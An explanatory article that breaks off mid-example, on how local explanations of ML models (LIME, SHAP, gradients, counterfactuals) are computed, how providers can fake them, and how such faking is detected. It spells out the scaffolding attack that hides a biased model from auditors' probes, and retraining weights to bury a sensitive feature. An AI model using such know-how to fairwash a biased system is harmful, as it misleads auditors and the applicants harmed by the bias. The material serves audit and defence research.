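# Adversarial attacks on local explanations of machine-learning models, and how lost explanatory content is measured

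## What does a local explanation say, and how is it computed?

When a bank screens loan applications with a machine-learning model, a refused applicant may ask why. The bank can seldom answer by describing the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a model's internal state can consist of millions of interconnected variables, which a layperson has little hope of reasoning about, and that companies have reasons to keep the details private, such as protecting trade secrets. Engineers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs, but the computation between them is hidden or too tangled to follow. The bank can instead offer a local post-hoc explanation, an account of this one prediction that a separate method produces after the model is trained. The bank is then the explanation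 provider, the party that runs the model and gives out its explanations.

A local explanation is most often an attribution, which scores each input feature (income, age, credit record) for its part in the prediction. It can also be a rule that covers the applicant, or an altered application that the model would have approved. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe local post-hoc methods as currently the most prominent way to get an explanation, amid a continuing debate over what the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act require.

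They also require a useful explanation to tell the reader something about the model that the prediction alone does not reveal. This additional information is the explanation's explanatory content. An applicant who is told that their application was rejected because of low income will expect a higher income to help, and will expect the model to make similar predictions for similar people. The explanation is misleading if those expectations are false, and uninformative if it supports no expectations about the model's other predictions. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation matches what the model does.

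### Gradients and integrated gradients

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ with $d$ features, for instance the estimated probability that an applicant will repay. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$\nabla f(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x),\dots,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x)\right),$$

whose $i$-th entry is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves slightly and the others stay put. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) already defines an explanation in this way, as the local gradient of the predicted probability. A small credit model from Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, makes the reading concrete. The model weighs gender at 0.9 and income at 0.1, with both features on a similar scale. Its gradient, taken before the final step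 that turns the score into a probability, is simply $(0.9, 0.1)$, and anyone who sees those two numbers can tell that the bank discriminates.

For nonlinear models, the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to how much an input matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore 0, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

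Their remedy, integrated gradients, begins at a baseline $x'$, a neutral reference input such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to $x$, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

With baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output. In general, the scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 calls to the model are enough to approximate the integral.

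Someone has to choose the baseline, and the scores can depend on that choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 1/2 from the baseline $(0,0)$. From $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, since only the second feature changes along the path. Both results are valid because the scores divide up the difference between the output at the point and the output at the baseline, so each baseline defines a different comparison.

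### LIME: a straight line through perturbed copies

Gradients require a differentiable model and access to its derivatives. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which requires only query access to the model. LIME is based on the idea that even a complicated function may be roughly linear close to one point.

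The method first redescribes the input as components that a person can recognise, each of them present or absent: words in a text, patches in an image. It makes many perturbed copies by removing components at random, and it queries the model on every copy $z$. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the answers:

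$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $z'$ is a binary vector marking which features are present in the copy $z$, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity, in this case by capping the number of features with non-zero weights. The weights of $g$ are the attribution. In Ribeiro and colleagues' medical example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

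For tables of numbers, a perturbed copy is usually the original row plus noise. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) made these copies by adding a draw from a standard normal distribution to every feature.

An unmanipulated LIME explanation can have substantial explanatory content. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of a single post gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This one explanation therefore revealed a flaw in the classifier as a whole that was not apparent from its accuracy.

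Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a model may be strongly curved even near the input, in which case no linear explanation will be faithful. They suggest estimating faithfulness by checking how well $g$ fits the model on the perturbed copies. This check measures agreement on artificial inputs, so a good fit is no evidence about how the model treats real applicants, a limit that matters for attacks.

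### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the form $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z'_i$, which is a starting value plus one score for each feature that is present. They then imposed three conditions on the scores.

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores must add up exactly to the model's output $f(x)$.
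- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall.

Only one set of scores meets all three, namely the Shapley values, which game theorists have used since 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. The resulting method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations):

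$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. If we reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in output, $\phi_i$ is the average credit of feature $i$ over all possible orders.

A trained model cannot usually run with half its inputs missing, so $v(S)$ needs a convention for absent features. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the known features, and then simplify by assuming that the features are independent. The standard implementation accordingly fills the gaps from background data, a sample of reference inputs. It keeps the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, splices in the remaining values from a background row $X$, queries the model, and averages over the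 rows:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

With no features known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average output over the background. That is the starting value $\phi_0$, so local accuracy becomes the rule

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

Suppose a model outputs 1 (approve) only if two yes/no features are both 1, say a steady job and a clean credit record, and that in the background data each feature is independently 1 half the time. The applicant has both, so $x=(1,1)$ and $f(x)=1$. With neither feature known, the model outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so $v(\varnothing)=1/4$. With one feature known to be 1, it outputs 1 half the time, so $v=1/2$. With both known, $v=1$. If the job is revealed first, it raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, a contribution of 1/4. If it is revealed second,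 it raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, a contribution of 1/2. The job's score is the average of these contributions, 3/8. By symmetry, the credit record also scores 3/8, and the two scores sum to 3/4, which equals $1-1/4$ as the rule requires.

For an applicant with a clean record but no steady job, the same arithmetic gives $-3/8$ for the job and $+1/8$ for the record. These sum to $-1/4$, which is the prediction (0) minus the same average.

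Local accuracy fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. Scores of 5/8 and 1/8 would also sum to 3/4, so an explanation can satisfy local accuracy and still credit the wrong feature.

The formula sums over every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, samples subsets instead. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression of the LIME kind yields the Shapley values if each pattern of present and absent features, with $k$ present, has the weight $(d-1)/\big[\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)\big]$. LIME and Kernel SHAP both query the model on altered copies of the input and fit a linear model to the outputs, but they differ in how they make and weight the copies. Users often also shrink the background dataset to reduce the number of queries. Slack and colleagues, for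 example, ran Kernel SHAP with ten cluster centres in place of the whole dataset.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

A reader of an attribution has no way of telling how far it reaches. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, show LIME giving the word "not" a positive weight in a film review where it belongs to "not bad", and a reader might wrongly carry that over to the next review. Their alternative is an if-then rule, the anchor, which comes with a stated reach. A rule $A$ that the input $x$ satisfies is an anchor if

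$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\big[\mathbf 1\{f(z)=f(x)\}\big]\ \ge\ \tau,$$

that is, if the model gives the same answer on at least a share $\tau$ of the perturbed inputs $z$ that also satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.95. The rule's coverage is the probability that a random input from the perturbation distribution $D$ satisfies it, and among valid anchors they prefer the one with the greatest coverage. In the basic version of the search, the software starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, each time keeping the candidate with the highest estimated precision.

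For a model that predicts which loans on the Lending Club website will go bad, one anchor predicts a bad loan if the applicant's FICO score (an American credit rating) is 649 or less. Another predicts a good loan if the score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000. An applicant can apply such a rule without arithmetic.

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. In the example that Wachter and colleagues give, the bank refused a loan to someone earning £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a point, the software searches for an input $x'$ that gets the desired output $y'$ and lies as near as possible to the original:

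$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

In practice the software raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of its spread, so a given change counts as smaller for a feature that varies more among real people. This distance also favours changing only a few features, which makes the result easier to communicate.

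A reader can infer more from a counterfactual if the search found the nearest input with the opposite outcome. Every input closer to the applicant then gets the same decision as the applicant, so the explanation covers a whole neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues call this a strong counterfactual. A weak counterfactual is any input with the opposite outcome, and it shows the model's decision at only one point besides the applicant's. Real software uses heuristic search, which cannot guarantee a strong counterfactual.

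Counterfactuals can also be misread as evidence of fairness. If the nearest successful application differs in race, the decision depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part, because, as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual describes only some of the features on which a decision depends. In their experiment on law-school grades, counterfactuals for a biased network changed the race of black students but not that of white students.

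### The data manifold

Real inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. This part is called the data manifold. Suppose a bank records each applicant's gender, income and tax paid, and tax is always 40% of income. Each applicant is a point in three-dimensional space, but every point lies on the plane where tax equals 0.4 times income. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case, in which a few hidden factors generate many features, so the features must obey constraints. An off-manifold input breaks at least one of these constraints.

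SHAP routinely breaks the dependencies between features because it combines values from different rows as if the features were independent. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) notes that with census data, this can pair "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. LIME's noise has a similar effect. Slack and colleagues added LIME-style perturbations to COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and projected the real and perturbed points onto two dimensions. Even in this projection, the perturbed points were distributed very differently from the real ones.

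The other methods can also lead off the data manifold. An early counterfactual search by Wachter and colleagues used a badly scaled distance and produced counterfactual students with a grade average of $-1.6$. When Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for photographs, they pasted other images over everything outside the rule, and the model confidently classified pictures with no dog's legs as beagles. A gradient is taken at a real input, but most of its entries can still describe directions that lead off the manifold. Anders and colleagues explain that training determines the model only in directions along the manifold, and that high-dimensional data has far more directions off the manifold than along it.

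This can distort explanations even when nobody intends to deceive. Frye and colleagues built artificial datasets with 20 features and designed the outliers to break the usual correlations in the first five. A detector found every outlier. SHAP with spliced inputs should have ranked those five features highest, but it failed to do so in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two-thirds at the highest noise level.

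If half of all applicants have both a steady job and a clean record and the other half have neither, the earlier two-feature loan model gives the same output as a model that checks only the job for every applicant who could exist. But for an applicant with both features, SHAP with spliced background data gives $(1/4,1/4)$ for the original model and $(1/2,0)$ for the job-only model. Both sets of scores satisfy local accuracy. They differ only because the models give different outputs for a person with a job and a bad record, and no such person exists.

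Frye and colleagues propose to fill the gaps only with values that are compatible with the known ones, using $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Models that agree on the data then always get the same explanation, here $(1/4,1/4)$ for both. The drawback is that the credit record gets a quarter even in the second model, which ignores it. Frye and colleagues accept this because they think the score should reflect the information a feature carries. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, consider such scores misleading because they depend too heavily on the data distribution, and propose a third variant that evaluates the model only on the manifold. The dispute is over whether an attribution should measure the model's formula or its behaviour on real people. The standard implementation, which uses independent background values, does not cleanly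 measure either one.

### Who attacks, and what the attacker may change

A model's outputs can change off the data manifold without any customer noticing, which is one reason explanations can be faked. The most obvious suspect is the explanation provider. In Anders and colleagues' example, a bank that based its decision on gender has a motive to show that it used financial grounds. Making an unfair model look fair in this way is called fairwashing. Third parties may also want to mislead the analyst who reads the explanation, for example by submitting an altered image or tampering with a model before its owner deploys it.

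Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, sort attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the input, the model, or the entire system that produces predictions and explanations. Explainer settings, such as the background data or the baseline, are part of the system, but they should have their own row because a provider can change them without changing the model.

| What changes | Who is placed to change it | What must stay fixed |
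|---|---|---|
| One input | Anyone who can submit or alter inputs | The model, and its prediction for that input |
| The model | The provider, or a third party with access to training | Predictions on real inputs |
| Explainer settings | Whoever runs the explanation method | The model, and so every prediction |
| The whole system | The provider | The predictions that customers receive |

How a provider can cheat depends on who runs the explanation method. In the setting that Slack and colleagues study, the provider must give black-box access to customers and regulators, who run LIME or SHAP themselves, so it can cheat only through the model. If the provider computes the explanations, it also controls the method's settings, and it could even take predictions from one model and explanations from another.

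An attacker who alters an input must usually keep it within a small distance of the original, so that a person sees no difference. Sometimes the attacker controls only one patch of an image, or needs a single alteration that works on many inputs. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write $g(f,x)$ for the explanation of model $f$'s prediction on input $x$. In the basic case, the attacker replaces $x$ with $x'$ so that $g(f,x)\neq g(f,x')$ while $f(x)\approx f(x')$. An attacker who targets the model instead replaces $f$ with $f'$ and must keep the predictions similar across the data.

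Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish two ways of checking the last condition. One compares the accuracy of the two models. The other is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the manipulated model $\tilde f$ predicts the same class as the original:

$$\mathrm{agreement}=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\tilde f(x)=f(x)\big].$$

Agreement is a stricter test than equal accuracy, because two yes/no classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of cases if they make their mistakes on different cases.

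The choice of $P$ matters more than the choice between the two tests. If $P$ covers only real inputs, a manipulated model can score 100% and still behave in any way off the data manifold, where LIME and SHAP make many of their queries. Both methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so if the two models had to give the same full output on every possible input, their explanations would also be the same, apart from sampling noise.

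## How can a biased model hide from LIME and SHAP?

LIME and Kernel SHAP query a model on altered copies of an input, many of which lie off the data manifold. A provider that can tell these copies from real applications can run two models, a biased one for the applicants and a harmless one for the copies. Slack and colleagues introduced this scheme, called the scaffolding attack. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during the tests.

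### Building the wrapper

The attacker begins with a biased model $f$, a harmless model $\psi$ that uses only features unrelated to the sensitive one, and a sample of real records.

1. The attacker makes altered copies of the records, or probes, as the explanation method would: by adding noise to every feature for LIME, or by splicing in background values for SHAP.
2. They label the original records "real" and the copies "probe". A copy that is identical to a record in the sample counts as real.
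3. On these labelled examples they train a detector $d$. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees (100 in this case).
4. They join the three parts into one model:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } d(x)=\text{real},\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } d(x)=\text{probe}.\end{cases}$$

Customers and auditors can query only $e$. By choosing $\psi$, the attacker also chooses which features the explanations show. The construction doesn't depend on how $f$ works internally, so the wrapper can hold any biased model.

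### A case small enough to check by hand

Let $f$ output 1 ("high risk") exactly when race is 1, and let $\psi$ output the value of $u$, an irrelevant yes/no feature such as whether the application arrived on an even-numbered day. Ann and Bea both have race 1, but Ann has $u=1$ and Bea has $u=0$. Their records also contain other details, which no two applicants share. Assume a perfect detector, which accepts values of race and $u$ as real only if they belong to the person with those other details.

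The SHAP background is a single row with race and $u$ both 0. To keep the sums short, let that row match the applicant in everything else, so that all the other details score zero. SHAP then needs four outputs for each woman:

| Features known | Query for Ann (1,1) | Query for Bea (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0,0), a probe: $\psi=0$ | (0,0), a probe: $\psi=0$ |
| Race | (1,0), a probe: $\psi=0$ | (1,0), her real record: $f=1$ |
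| $u$ | (0,1), a probe: $\psi=1$ | (0,0), a probe: $\psi=0$ |
| Both | (1,1), her real record: $f=1$ | (1,0), her real record: $f=1$ |

Revealing Ann's race never changes the output, which stays at 0 if race is revealed before $u$ and at 1 if it is revealed after. Revealing $u$ raises the output from 0 to 1 in either order. SHAP therefore gives race a score of 0 and $u$ a score of 1, although race alone decided her case. These scores still satisfy local accuracy, because they sum to the prediction minus the background prediction.

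The attack fails on Bea. Hiding her $u$ replaces her 0 with the background's 0, so the copy is identical to her real record and the wrapper returns the biased prediction. Race gets its full credit of 1, and $u$ gets 0.

SHAP leaves a trace of the bias even when no copy coincides with a real record, because one of its queries is always the complete record, which goes to $f$. If all the other queries go to $\psi$, the Shapley formula gives each of the $d$ features the score

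$$\phi_i(e)=\phi_i(\psi)+\frac{f(x)-\psi(x)}{d}.$$

When the two models' predictions for an applicant differ, SHAP divides the difference equally among all the features. Race then gets the same score as every other feature that $\psi$ ignores, which is very small if there are many features. LIME's scores don't have to add up to the prediction. In one COMPAS explanation from Slack and colleagues, the attack changed LIME's weight for race from $-0.42$ to 0.0 and its weight for the irrelevant feature from 0.0 to 0.42.

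### How well the attack worked

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, training on 90% of the records and testing on the rest. For the COMPAS defendants, the biased rule predicted high risk if the person was African American. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, and the biased rule predicted the violent crime rate only from the percentage of residents who were white. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, and the biased rule classified them by gender.

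On the first two datasets, the harmless model used one or two made-up features, uncorrelated with race, as decoys. On German Credit, the decoy was a real feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows the share of test records on which the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanation, and how often the wrapped model's output matched the biased model's.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
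|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, one decoy: lost first place | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP, one decoy: lost first place | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP, two decoys: lost first place | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Agreement rate, wrapper built for LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement rate, wrapper built for SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The attack almost completely succeeds against LIME. The model made the biased decision for every real person, and when it used two decoy features, they took the top two places in nearly all explanations.

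The results against SHAP are weaker than the first-place figures suggest. SHAP's probes keep some of the applicant's true values, which makes them harder to tell from real records, so the detector sent some real people to the harmless model. If the harmless model is a fair coin flip, it matches the biased rule half the time, so an agreement rate of 75% means that about half of the real communities were getting the harmless model. The explanations therefore looked clean partly because the system discriminated less.

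The size of that drawback varies, however. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) rebuilt the attack with a somewhat different setup and reached agreement rates of 97% to 99% on Communities and Crime, 91% to 93% on COMPAS and 83% on German Credit.

Two decoys worked less well than one because of local accuracy. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP tends to spread the required total over several features when no single feature accounts for it. Their harmless model output 1 when exactly one of the two decoys was 1. If the background contains all four combinations equally often, the average output is 1/2, and knowing one decoy leaves it at 1/2. For an applicant with output 1, the two decoys split the 1/2 difference from the average and score 1/4 each, while a single decoy would have scored the whole 1/2. Race can then rank first again with a smaller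 leftover score.

Whether these remaining cases matter depends on who reads the explanations. A refused applicant sees only one, which may not reveal the bias. An auditor who collected a hundred SHAP explanations of the COMPAS model would find race ranked first in about 16 of them with one decoy and 33 with two, which is hard to overlook.

Slack and colleagues also varied the quality of the detector, measured by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector catches most probes and raises few false alarms. LIME still ranked race as the most important feature until the F1 score was fairly high, but the attack was very effective above 0.8. Against SHAP, the attack began to work at about 0.45 and improved gradually as the score rose, but only a very accurate detector hid the bias completely.

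The attacker needs to guess which method an auditor will run. Wrappers built for LIME were ineffective against SHAP, and wrappers built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The method's settings mattered much less. Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood made no difference, and a wrapper trained on SHAP with ten background clusters worked equally well when the test used five or fifteen.

Each of these biased rules uses only one sensitive feature. This makes them a hard test of concealment, because they contain no legitimate reasoning that could mask the bias. However, they do not show what happens when a model relies slightly on gender and heavily on credit history.

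### Probes that look more like real records

The detector works because the probes are unrealistic, so the obvious defence is to make them more realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the sampling in LIME and SHAP with data generators, which learn the distribution of the training data and produce new records that resemble it. They tried a neural network that compresses records and reconstructs them with random variation, a network built from bell-shaped curves, and a forest of random trees. They also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it, by giving the attacker the same generators for training the detector and trying the combinations of attacker and defender.

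The tree-based and curve-based generators made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but did not bring the same improvement on Communities and Crime. Many features in that dataset are shares of a whole, such as the percentages of white and Asian residents, which must add up to 1. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators fail to capture such strict constraints, while the attacker's detector detects them. They also found that the compression network made LIME less robust than using no generator, and attribute this to badly chosen parameters.

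SHAP improved most with the tree-based generator but remained less robust than the improved LIME. It still replaces part of the applicant's record with generated values, and the combined record can be unrealistic even if the generated one was realistic. An older Shapley method called IME was already quite robust with its original sampling. IME also substitutes existing feature values into the record, but it averages the resulting changes in the prediction directly instead of fitting a linear model.

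An attacker can also have the wrapper use the biased model only when the detector is very sure that a record is real. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied this certainty threshold in a further test on COMPAS. Stricter thresholds hid the bias better, although the researchers judged that race still ranked first in the explanations often enough to alert a regulator. A strict threshold also limits how much the attacker can discriminate, because the wrapper uses the harmless model for more real people.

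Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, keep real background rows but give more weight to those that resemble the applicant. In their Neighbourhood SHAP, the value of knowing the features in $S$ is a weighted average over background rows $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(L)}$:

$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_{l} w_l\, f\big(x_S,x^{(l)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_{l} w_l},\qquad w_l=\exp\!\big(-D(x_{\bar S},x^{(l)}_{\bar S})^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

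$D$ is a distance, and a smaller $\sigma$ means a tighter neighbourhood. Values spliced in from a similar person are less likely to create an impossible person. Two kinds of detector, trained afresh on these probes, became significantly worse at spotting them as $\sigma$ shrank. In a repeat of the COMPAS attack, the decoy had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share of the credit than under Kernel SHAP. The COMPAS result comes from only ten randomly chosen people.

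Tightening the neighbourhood also changes what the scores measure. Ordinary SHAP compares an applicant with the whole population, while Neighbourhood SHAP compares them with similar applicants. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues showed the difference by explaining a model's prediction of bicycle rentals on a very warm day. Temperature scored positive against all days, because people cycle more in warm weather, but negative against similar days, because very hot weather puts them off. Each score is correct for its own comparison. But as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so does every score, so an auditor who keeps tightening the neighbourhood for safety eventually gets an empty explanation.

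A third option is to write down which combinations are impossible. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues in which users supply constraints that the perturbed copies must obey. This version resisted the attack in experiments, and a difference between its explanation and the ordinary one can expose a discriminatory model. Carmichael and Scheirer object that the method requires discrete data and needs experts to write the constraints by hand.

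### Shapley values on the data manifold

The on-manifold Shapley values of Frye and colleagues go further, since they fill in missing features only with values compatible with the known ones. If the computation is exact, every query is a realistic record, so there are no unrealistic queries to detect and the wrapper uses the biased model for every query.

The drawback, as in the earlier loan example, is that a feature the model ignores can get credit. Suppose a model predicts 1 exactly when race is 1, and postcode, coded 0 or 1, matches race for 90% of people. Half of all people have race 1, and half have postcode 1. For someone with both equal to 1, the expected output is 0.5 with nothing known, 1 once race is known, and 0.9 if only postcode is known. Race scores

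$$\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.9)\big]=0.3,$$

and postcode scores 0.2, although the model never uses it. SHAP with spliced inputs would have given race 0.5 and postcode 0.

A dishonest provider can exploit this sharing of credit. If the data contain four other features that always match race, on-manifold Shapley values divide the 0.5 equally among the five, so race gets only 0.1. The provider doesn't need to change its predictions or build a wrapper.

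Frye and colleagues see the sharing as a strength, because ordinary SHAP can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. If the roles in the example are swapped, so that the model uses postcode and ignores race, spliced SHAP gives race 0, which makes the model look unbiased. On-manifold SHAP gives race 0.2, which reflects the model's different treatment of the two groups.

Exact computation is also infeasible for most data, so Frye and colleagues offer two approximations. One uses a generative model to fill in the missing features, but an attacker can train a detector on that model's flaws, as the results on Communities and Crime suggest. The other directly learns how the expected output depends on the known features. It can learn this from the explained model's predictions on real records, so the attacker has no unrealistic queries to detect, but Frye and colleagues acknowledge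 that it is less flexible.

The unrealistic inputs that on-manifold methods avoid can also be useful. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* proves that a feature can safely be dropped if its SHAP scores are small on average, provided that the average is taken over inputs that combine feature values as if they were independent, which can make the inputs unrealistic.

Users of standard software get little of this protection, because most methods in the SHAP library break the correlations between features, according to *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), which describes an attack through the choice of background rows. Even realistic probes would not stop every attack on Shapley values. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) presents attacks that exploit the averaging step by rearranging a model's outputs without changing their average. It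 argues that an attacker can always construct such an attack for other definitions of $v(S)$.

### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

LIME and SHAP start to fail at different levels of detector quality, so combining them might withstand a better detector than either can alone. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) first repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined method identified race correctly in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which that rate fell more gradually than LIME's.

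The detectors in this test were built for LIME alone or SHAP alone. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a detector built for the combination, and leave that to future work. An attacker who knew of the defence could train a detector on both kinds of probe.

Multiplication is also a questionable way to combine the scores. If LIME gives race a score of exactly 0, as it did in the example from Slack and colleagues, the product is 0 whatever the SHAP score is. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so the product loses the direction of a feature's effect. So far, multiplying the scores has been shown to help only against attackers who prepared for just one of the two methods.

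### Looking for the switch between models

Carmichael and Scheirer keep the probes unchanged and look for signs that the model is switching its behavior. A wrapped model treats a real defendant differently from a slightly altered copy, so its predictions on probes should differ from its predictions on nearby real people.

Their auditor first collects real records and queries the model on them. For any further input, the auditor finds the 15 nearest real records and divides them into those with the same predicted label and those with the other label. With $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ as the distances to the farthest member of each group, the input's score is

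$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}.$$

If a group is empty, its distance counts as infinite. A probe whose neighbours all have the opposite label therefore scores 0, the most abnormal value possible.

To test for an attack, the auditor scores a set of real records and a set of probes, then measures how much more the probes' scores concentrate at the low end. This measure, $\Delta$, is the area under the cumulative curve of the probes' scores minus the same area for the real records. The auditor treats a value above some threshold as evidence of an attack. Where the table lists two attacked values, the first is for one decoy and the second for two.

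| $\Delta$ | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, no attack | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| LIME, attack | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| SHAP, no attack | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| SHAP, attack | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13, 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the attacked models from the others, a comfortable margin. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. Over ten repetitions, the values at both edges of that gap had a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the gap itself. Carmichael and Scheirer found the gap by comparing models they knew to be attacked or clean. An auditor with one unknown model can't make that comparison, so a LIME value of 0.12 would be weak evidence either way.

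The same scores can repair an explanation. The software discards probes that score below a threshold, draws new ones until it has enough, and fits the explanation to the probes it kept. On COMPAS, this returned race to first place under both LIME and SHAP. The exception was LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where race ranked second more often but did not return to first. The method performed almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data, but the auditor must still obtain realistic records independently of the provider, which Carmichael and Scheirer concede can be expensive or difficult.

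They also consider a provider who expects the test and could watch for bursts of queries about near-identical people, then use the harmless model for the whole burst, including the real record. They suggest shuffling the queries so that probes of different people alternate, but they report no experiment with such an attacker. They also did not test a provider who uses the wrapper only occasionally, and they cite earlier work which found that rare manipulation can be hard to detect.

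The provider can also do without the wrapper and train the concealment into the model's own weights. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) reports that the anomaly test misses such a model.

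## How can a model be retrained to show a false explanation?

A provider that controls training can adjust a single model's weights to produce the explanations the provider wants, while keeping the model's predictions on real inputs exactly or nearly the same.

### Burying gender under income and tax

The credit model from Anders and colleagues has weights of 0.9 for gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 for income. Suppose the bank adds the tax each applicant paid as a third feature, with a weight of 0. Tax is always 40% of income, so every real applicant satisfies

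$$0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}}=0 .$$

The bank can add any multiple of the left-hand side to the model's score, because for real applicants it is adding zero. With a multiple of 1000, the weights become

$$(0.9,\;0.1,\;0)+1000\,(0,\;0.4,\;-1)=(0.9,\;400.1,\;-1000).$$

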